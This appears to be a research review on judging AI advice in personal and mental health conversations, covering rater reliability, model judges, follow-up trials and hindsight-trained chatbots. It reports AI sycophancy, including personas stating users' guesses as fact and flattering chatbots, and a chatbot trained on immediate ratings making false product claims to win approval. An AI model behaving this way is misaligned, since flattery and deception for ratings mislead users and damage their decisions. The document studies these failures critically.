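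Both personas comforted users more than the default (friend +0.35 standard deviations, therapist +0.48). But the friend endorsed more than the default (+0.21) and reframed slightly less (−0.08), while the therapist endorsed less (−0.10) and reframed more (+0.22). The friend was 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist to state the user's guesses about motives or outcomes as fact, and 7 points more likely to agree about blame. It was no more likely to heighten the emotion, so its endorsement was often calm in tone. Answers to venting posts contained more endorsement than answers to requests for advice.

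### What experts and lay raters noticed

Chi and colleagues then had two raters from a university's professional counselling programme each code the same 60 answers. The raters did not know the persona or the model judges' scores. The researchers had chosen the 60 to include answers with high and low Endorse scores.

The researchers also recruited 94 adults in the United States. Each read one post and its three answers in random order, without being told about the personas or that an AI had written the answers. About three people rated each answer, using a simplified version of the rubric and scales from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and desirability.

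The first three columns of figures in the table give weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises small disagreements less than large ones. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The fourth column gives the intraclass correlation for a single lay rater. The last two compare the lay majority's verdict on whether a behaviour was present with the verdict both experts agreed on.

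| Behaviour | The two experts | Qwen and the experts' average | Claude and the experts' average | Single lay raters | Present cases the lay majority caught | Absent cases it correctly left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 60% | 86% |

Lay raters identified only 60% of the cases of endorsement that both experts had confirmed. That figure is based on just 30 labels, 18 of them correct, and its margin of error runs from 42% to 75%. It also excludes the cases on which the experts disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

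The experts agreed only modestly on Endorse. Their kappa was 0.40, with an uncertainty range of 0.04 to 0.64, so their labels are not a firm standard for judging other raters. Like the three psychiatrists who scored mental health answers, they had training and a shared rubric and still disagreed. This may be partly because the rubric is inconsistent. Raters are supposed to mark a behaviour as absent if it doesn't occur, but for several behaviours a strength of 1 is also defined as absence.

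The model judges' higher figures for Endorse don't mean that they outperformed the experts, because averaging two experts' scores removes some of each one's error. Averaging also helped the lay raters, whose average reached a kappa of 0.41 with the experts' average. As a group, they detected some of the endorsement, even though they rarely agreed on it individually.

Lay raters found the personas about equally helpful, giving average ratings of 2.73 to the default, 2.87 to the friend and 2.78 to the therapist. The difference between friend and therapist fell within the half-point margin that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. Raters could partly tell the personas apart, identifying the right one 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

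People may prefer endorsement even though they rated the friend and therapist similarly. The two personas differed by only 0.31 standard deviations on Endorse, so a modest preference could easily go unnoticed. Cheng's experiments, which did find a preference for agreement, compared answers with opposite verdicts. Still, a developer who looked only at the helpfulness ratings would not discover that the friend endorsed users' accounts more often.

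The lay raters were also reading about other people's problems, and the people who wrote the posts might have rated the answers differently. The experts coded whether an answer endorsed the writer's account but did not assess whether that endorsement was warranted.

### Why the total can look right

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 answers endorse the user's account and that lay raters have the error rates in the table. The raters would correctly flag 60% of the 300, or 180 answers, and wrongly flag 14% of the other 700, or 98 answers.

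| | Flagged as endorsing | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that endorse | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Answers that don't | 98 | 602 | 700 |
| Total | 278 | 722 | 1,000 |

A developer who only wanted the total would get 278, which is close to the true count of 300. But 218 labels are wrong, and more than a third of the flagged answers don't endorse anything. If the developer used the labels to penalise endorsement in training, they would wrongly penalise 98 answers and miss 120 that do endorse something.

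The total is close because the misses and false alarms happen to nearly cancel out. If only 100 answers endorsed the user, lay raters would flag 60 of them and 126 of the others, for a total of 186, almost twice the true number. If 600 did, they would flag 360 and 56, for a total of 416. A true increase from 300 to 600 would therefore look like an increase from 278 to 416. In general,

measured change = (share caught + share correctly left unmarked − 1) × true change

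which here is 0.60 + 0.86 − 1 = 0.46 times the true change. At these error rates, a true difference of 13 percentage points between two personas would look like a difference of 6. Researchers might miss it altogether in a small sample.

### How unreliable scores weaken a correlation

Random errors also make a relationship look weaker than it is. Suppose researchers want to know whether wiser advice gets higher ratings, and that perfect measures of wisdom and of users' liking would have a correlation of 0.5. In practice, the judges' wisdom scores have a reliability of 0.4 and the users' ratings have a reliability of 0.7. The researchers should then expect

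observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

= 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.7) = 0.26

The errors add variation that the wisdom and liking scores don't share, which weakens the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.5 means that one measure accounts for 25% of the variation in the other. At 0.26, it accounts for only 7%, and the researchers might conclude that users barely notice wisdom when much of the problem is that the judges score it inconsistently.

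Averaging three judges' wisdom scores would raise their reliability from 0.4 to 0.67, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, and the expected correlation with users' ratings to 0.34. Researchers can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities.

That correction is risky when the reliability is uncertain. If the judges' reliability were 0.04, the lowest value consistent with the two experts' agreement on Endorse, the correction would raise the correlation from 0.26 to above 1, which is impossible. The correction also assumes that judges and users make unrelated errors. If both rate long answers higher whether or not the advice is wise, the correlation will already be too high, and the correction will raise it further.

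### Young people and professionals

Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026), in *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, had young people and professionals rate the same answers to 36 questions about mental health. The questions came from ung.no, a Norwegian government service where professionals answer young people's questions. Each had two answers, the one published on the service and one that GPT-4 wrote in May 2023. The raters were 123 students aged 16 to 20 and 31 of the service's own psychologists, social workers and educators. Each rated the answers to two questions without knowing who had written which.

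The students rated ChatGPT's answers higher than the professionals' answers for relevance and usefulness. The professionals rated the two sources about the same. When asked which answers they would recommend, 52% of students favoured ChatGPT's and 19% favoured the human answers. Among professionals, 42% favoured ChatGPT's and 35% favoured the human answers. The rest were divided or had no preference.

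The difference between the professionals' and the students' recommendations was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in their scores after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. These results don't establish that the professionals noticed weaknesses in answers the students liked. But with only 31 professionals, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

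The clearest contrast was that 84% of the professionals mentioned at least one problem with an answer in their written comments, compared with 49% of the students. Professionals were more likely to object that an answer was too detailed, used difficult words or was too factual in tone. Students more often praised ChatGPT's concrete suggestions and clear layout. People can therefore recommend an answer overall and still raise objections when they have to explain why.

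The professionals weren't fully independent, because they worked for the service that had published the human answers. They may have recognised its style or preferred answers that followed its guidelines. The students were judging answers to other people's questions. The researchers had also excluded questions about suicidal thoughts, sexual abuse and eating disorders, where professional training might matter most.

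Ratings from the people who received the replies are rarer. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three AI models assess 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another party offered support. Experts and crowdworkers often disagreed, with a median kappa of 0.33. Crowdworkers gave higher average scores on 18 of 21 measures. When experts found a reply dismissive, such as one that began "Yea, we all wish things were different", at least one crowdworker often thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding.

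For some measures of empathy, the people seeking support also rated the replies they received. Crowdworkers agreed with them more (median kappa 0.33) than experts did (0.11). Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues suspect that both seekers and crowdworkers inflated their scores out of politeness. But only the person seeking support knows whether they felt understood, so the experts may be wrong when they disagree on that question. Anyone can check the text, though, to see whether a reply treats a guess about the brother as fact.

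Professionals don't always prefer human advice. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists rated answers from AI models and licensed therapists, and the AI answers scored higher on every quality they rated.

### Can a model judge stand in for a clinician?

Clinicians are too expensive to check thousands of answers, so researchers often have a few of them validate a model judge, then use the model to rate the rest. In the 200 support conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro's median kappa with the experts was 0.60, about the same as the experts' 0.58 with one another. Its kappa was only 0.17 for recognising when a reply dismissed someone's emotions, so a good median can hide poor agreement on a behaviour that could do real harm.

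*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four AI judges with three experts who had psychiatric training. Both groups scored replies to 1,000 mental health conversations on seven qualities. The researchers excluded each AI judge's scores for its own answers, then averaged the remaining scores for each AI model.

The judges ranked the models by quality of guidance much as the experts did, with consistency between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their empathy rankings were also similar to the experts', but their empathy scores were 0.58 to 0.82 points higher on a five-point scale. If a judge always adds the same amount, subtracting it corrects the scores. The judges agreed less with the experts on safety, where consistency was between 0.26 and 0.69.

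Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging safety takes expertise the models lack. Another possible reason is that the experts' average safety scores for the nine models were close together. They ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance, so small errors could easily change the order. Researchers could test the two explanations by including more answers that the experts consider unsafe.

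Ranking models is also easier than scoring individual answers, because averaging over 1,000 conversations cancels out many errors. The judges' guidance scores for individual answers typically differed from the experts' by about a point. These errors matter in training, where the reward depends on individual answers.

In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) also found that model judges scored AI answers too generously and overlooked safety concerns that mental health professionals had raised. The researchers recruited 100 professionals, and five of them independently assessed each answer to 100 real questions without knowing who had written it. The professionals had to quote the passages they objected to and explain why.

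The professionals' overall scores didn't reflect all their concerns. They rated Llama 3.3's answers 4.29 out of 5 for overall quality and GPT-4's only 3.28, but they flagged Llama's answers for unauthorised medical advice, such as recommending a therapy technique, twice as often (14% against 7%).

Model judges can also be too cautious. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a test of chatbot safety in mental health. Clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and their agreement with model judges was at least as high. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study focused on suicide risk, the judge most often disagreed with clinicians by rating an answer potentially very harmful when they considered it best practice. The team had narrowed the test's questions and put them in a fixed order, which may have improved agreement. Because the judges erred in opposite directions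 on the two tests, a developer can't assume that a judge validated on one rubric will err in the same direction on another.

A judge's correlation with clinicians can be modest partly because clinicians rate inconsistently. *TherapyGym* (2026) reports that its model judge's scores for therapy skills correlated with expert ratings at 0.56 on average, and that an earlier study had put the reliability of human ratings on the same scale at 0.59. If the same reliability applies here, even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about √0.59 ≈ 0.77 with a single human rater. This estimate is rough because the reliability comes from different raters, but 0.56 is a better result against a maximum of about 0.77 than against 1.

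### When a model judge is not independent

A model judge has no stake in the quarrel with the brother, but it may still share the preferences it is supposed to check. Developers may have trained it on ratings from people who liked long, agreeable answers and failed to notice endorsement. If it favors the same kinds of answer as users, its agreement with them doesn't confirm that the advice is good. Outsiders usually can't rule this out, because developers rarely publish their preference data.

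The risk is most obvious when a model scores its own answers or those of a closely related model, as when Anthropic had Claude grade Claude's advice about relationships. Chi and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.3 score answers it had written and comparing its scores with Qwen's. For the three Endorse behaviours combined, kappa was 0.78, and the main conclusions were the same with either judge. This suggests that self-scoring did little to distort the results in that case, though it doesn't rule out blind spots shared by both models, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

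Chi's team used Qwen's own Endorse scores to select answers for the experts, so that the sample would include enough high and low cases. Clear cases at both ends are easier to agree on, so the agreement of 0.63 to 0.65 may be higher than the judges would reach on ordinary answers.

Adding more judges won't help much if they make the same mistakes. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared a single model judge with a panel of models on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, and the single judge did slightly better. Clinicians helped write the criteria, but people without expertise in the field applied them to produce the reference ratings, so a judge's agreement with those ratings doesn't show that it would agree with clinicians.

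A better test of independence would focus on answers that clinicians and users rate differently. Suppose the two groups agree on 800 of 1,000 answers. A model judge that had only learned to copy users' preferences would agree with clinicians 80% of the time and look well validated, but it would match the users on the other 200 answers. Researchers should separately report how often the judge agrees with clinicians on those 200, and have a second group of clinicians check them, since some of the disagreements will be the first group's errors.

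## Does highly rated advice turn out well for the people who follow it?

Even a model judge that matched clinicians perfectly would assess advice before anyone had acted on it. To learn whether ratings predict results, researchers need to know how people rated their advice, what they did next and how it turned out. Most studies so far have measured only some of these.

### Do people follow AI advice, and does it help them?

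*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of personal advice that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran in July 2025. The researchers recruited 2,302 adults who broadly represented the UK population. About eight in nine spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The rest, a control group chosen at random, talked to it about a hobby or interest.

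The researchers also tested eight versions of the hidden instructions for the chatbot that discussed problems. Each version included or left out an emphasis on safety, a request for specific steps, and the participant's personal details and survey answers. A separate model checked every message and replaced any that looked harmful, so the participants had more protection than ordinary users.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received advice about hobbies. Personal details raised the figure for people who discussed a problem from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were least likely to follow advice about problems they considered very severe, but 62% still did.

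Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, sleep, work and social life, into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to where each group had started. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with a margin of error that included zero.

People who followed advice about a problem improved more than people who ignored it, by 0.11 at the follow-up. In the hobby group the difference was 0.17, so the 0.11 is weak evidence that the advice worked. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some participants may also have reported both because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it.

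Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show how either group would have felt without a conversation. The well-being score also covers sleep, mood and friendships, so it may hardly change when someone benefits from advice on a narrower problem, such as how to ask for different shifts. In one randomised comparison, people who got advice from a chatbot that had their personal details scored 0.05 higher at the follow-up than people whose chatbot did not, but they did no better than the hobby group.

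A trial of a well-being app had more positive results. Julie Cachia and colleagues, whose work appears in Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions to either Flourish, a generative AI app, or a waiting list. Over six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings, more resilience and less loneliness than those on the waiting list.

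A waiting list is a weaker test of an app than a conversation about hobbies, because students on the list know they are getting nothing, while those who get the app may expect to feel better. An app could therefore do better than a waiting list and still be no better for people than a 20-minute conversation about gardening.

### When a better-liked adviser changes nothing

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* compares ratings of advisers with a decision about real money. Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, they discussed the split with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or had no discussion.

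Participants rated the AI much higher than the human advisers, by 0.98 standard deviations for being rational, 0.92 for being trustworthy and 0.89 for the quality of its advice. They also rated it 0.63 standard deviations more sycophantic. The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences in donations was statistically significant.

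The advisers' suggestions help explain this. When they named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. When the researchers asked the AI directly to make the decision, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation it adapted to what people were already inclined to do, so the adviser participants liked more and the one they liked less mostly made similar recommendations.

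The unchanged donations don't show that the advice was bad. There is no correct amount to give, and someone who starts with a sensible plan should still have it after talking to a good adviser. In the family-dinner case, a user who was already leaning towards a private talk might rate answer B highly and have the same talk they would have had anyway, but more calmly.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. One participant cut their donation by £96 after talking to the AI, and another raised theirs by £72 after talking to a person. The study could also have missed a small overall effect. When AI advice was compared with no advice, the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if the advice made no difference as if it made some.

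### Three weeks of agreeable advice

The experiments by Cheng's team measured how people reacted to agreement in a single conversation, but people often return to the same assistant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a study that followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI.

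Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

The longer study included a neutral chatbot, which Cheng's experiments did not. Participants rated conversations with the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than those with the neutral one, felt better afterwards, and had stronger intentions to act on the advice. Agreement therefore raises ratings even when the alternative is neutral rather than disapproving.

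The higher ratings did not come with wider benefits. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot showed no more intellectual humility and felt no better understood by other people. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70). The gap between how inclined they were to ask friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller. The time they spent with other people changed little relative to the neutral group.

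Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people became less satisfied because they had started to measure the people in their lives against the chatbot. The neutral group felt better understood by people in their lives than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. This explanation relies on a statistical link between participants' answers, since the researchers did not separately vary how understood people felt.

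Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had registered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, so another study should check the result. Lower satisfaction isn't always harmful. Someone who realises a friend has been exploiting them may have good reason to be less satisfied with the friendship.

In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three versions and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic version won 54.6% of the choices. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

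### Good answers that people struggle to use

Medical scenarios, unlike questions about friendship, can have agreed answers against which to check people's decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of patients and asked what the patient should do and which conditions might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of ten scenarios, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Participants either consulted one of three AI models or used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website.

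| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

Participants missed out on much of the models' knowledge. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out important information. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, depending on the model, but participants left roughly half of those conditions out of their final answers. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct, so participants had to choose among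 them without knowing how.

In one scenario, the patient had symptoms of bleeding around the brain. Two participants described these symptoms to a model in very similar messages. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

A rater who reads a complete question and a finished answer would miss most of these problems, because the rater doesn't have to decide which symptoms to mention or which suggestion to believe.

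The study took place in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Its participants were also healthy, so the correct answers show what doctors would recommend, not what would have happened to a patient.

### Ratings given after the result

Users could instead rate advice after they see how it turned out. Luettgau and colleagues did a simple version of this at the follow-up by asking participants whether the advice had made them feel better. People who had followed it rated it about one point higher out of five than people who hadn't. But this was equally true of advice on personal problems and advice on hobbies.

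Clicks on Claude's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also provide some evidence. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up at a rate well below the baseline in conversations where they seemed to have already acted on Claude's words, or adopted its moral judgement, in a way that didn't reflect their own values. The rate was above the baseline in conversations where users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

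The contrast makes sense if hindsight lowers ratings only when people can see what went wrong. Someone who regrets sending a message can mark the conversation down, but someone who now believes an invented story of persecution has no reason to. But the evidence is partly circular, because the researchers often used expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify harmful actions and judgements. The clicks also applied to whole conversations, not to particular answers.

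Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether hindsight ratings would be better for training. They mainly used an invented shop in which a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television that can play 3D films. Only the chatbot can see which of three products have it. The researchers scored how well the customer did, which they called utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. For a suitable product,

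utility = price of the cheapest suitable product / price the customer paid

The researchers used simulated customers to train some chatbots on preferences formed immediately after the conversation and others on preferences formed after the customer had learned how the purchase turned out. In one test, a model trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average utility fell to −0.71. The same model trained with hindsight had a lower satisfaction score (0.41) but a higher average utility (0.18).

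The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two chatbots. Each person gave a rating after deciding what to do. Those who bought something then learned whether it had the feature they needed, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
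|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have judged the two chatbots equally good. First ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot were significantly related to how well the people who used it had done, but the researchers found no significant relationship for the other chatbot, perhaps because training had taught it to earn good ratings with false claims. When one customer asked for a television that could play 3D films, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that all three televisions could, although it had no information on whether the cheapest one did.

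This is the most direct comparison of ratings and results in these studies, but the purchases were not real. Customers could also learn immediately and with certainty whether the advice had been true.

### Can a model simulate what happens next?

Collecting real hindsight ratings takes time, and it would be unethical to let people follow bad advice to see how they felt afterwards. Liang and colleagues therefore used an AI model during training to simulate both the customer's decision and the result. The part that works out the result can be run without access to what the chatbot said. A persuasive chatbot could then influence what the customer buys, but not whether the television plays 3D films. The method still worked when a smaller, less accurate model ran the simulation, though average utility was lower.

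Preventing the chatbot from influencing the simulation doesn't make the simulation accurate. The shop had a list of each product's features, and there is no such list for a brother. Suppose that a hindsight rating is 5 when a quarrel ends well and 1 when it ends badly, and that private talks end well half the time. Their average rating is 3.0. Suppose also that speeches at dinner end well 30% of the time, but that the simulator, having learned from too many films in which a confrontation ends in tears and hugs, puts the figure at 70%. Then

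real average for the speech: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2

simulated average for the speech: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8

Training on the simulated ratings would favour the speech, even though the assistant had no way to manipulate them.

Simulated users may be unrealistic too. The preference of Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers matched that of most real people in all ten scenarios tested. Bean and colleagues had much less success with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants. Their results also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. The shoppers had one clearly stated requirement, but the patients had to work out which details mattered, which is closer to the position of someone describing a family quarrel.

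Another problem is that even a correct simulation may not reveal bad advice. One simulated customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot told the customer that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and would find that it had adjustable racks, but would have no way of knowing that they had overpaid by $180. The purchase had a utility of 770 / 950 = 0.81.

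Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to showing customers only the result of their own purchase. People who follow real advice also see only the result of the option they chose. If the speech at dinner gets the loan repaid, the user will probably rate answer A highly and never find out that the brother would have paid after a private talk.

### Problems with judging advice by its results

Luck can make good advice look bad. Suppose that private talks settle 60% of quarrels like this one and speeches settle 40%. If one user tries a talk and another tries a speech, only the talk works 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and only the speech works 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Both work or both fail in the remaining 48%. So when only one works, it is the speech, the worse advice, in 16 of every 52 cases, or 31%.

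Larger groups reduce the effect of luck. Researchers would need just under 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 40%. If the true rates were 52% and 48%, they would need about 2,450 in each group. Small differences in the quality of advice could matter a great deal to an assistant's millions of users but be too small for most trials to detect.

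Many measures of outcomes also depend on what people choose to report. Luettgau and colleagues had to rely on participants to report whether they had followed the advice. The donation study avoided this problem because the researchers had promised to carry out the winner's decision, but few personal decisions can be recorded this way.

Dropout can also distort the results. About 5% of the participants in the UK trial didn't return for the follow-up. If none of them had followed the advice, the true share would be about 72% instead of 75.6%, and if all of them had, it would be about 77%, so dropout has little effect on that figure. In the three-week study, 15.7% of people with a chatbot didn't finish all 12 conversations. Similar numbers left each chatbot group, but their reasons may have differed. If some tired of being challenged and others of being flattered, the people who remained in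 each group would no longer be comparable.

A few weeks is also a short time to judge personal advice. It may be long enough to arrange a difficult conversation, but not to find out whether leaving a job was wise. The timing of a measurement can also change how conversations compare. Right after their 20-minute conversations, people in the UK trial felt better if they had talked about hobbies, but that advantage was gone two to three weeks later.

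Measuring outcomes only for the user can also miss harm to other people. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot gave more self-focused advice that was less considerate of others than the other chatbots did, but they measured the advice's effects only on the people who received it. A user who humiliates a brother, recovers money from him and feels respected would report a good outcome and rate the advice highly in hindsight.

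Researchers could ask the other people involved, if the user agreed. They might send a short questionnaire to a sibling, partner or colleague before the user gets advice and again some months later. A brother could report that he no longer comes to family dinners, which the user might have counted as a success. Some users would refuse, most likely those with the worst conflicts, and an invitation could itself start an argument.
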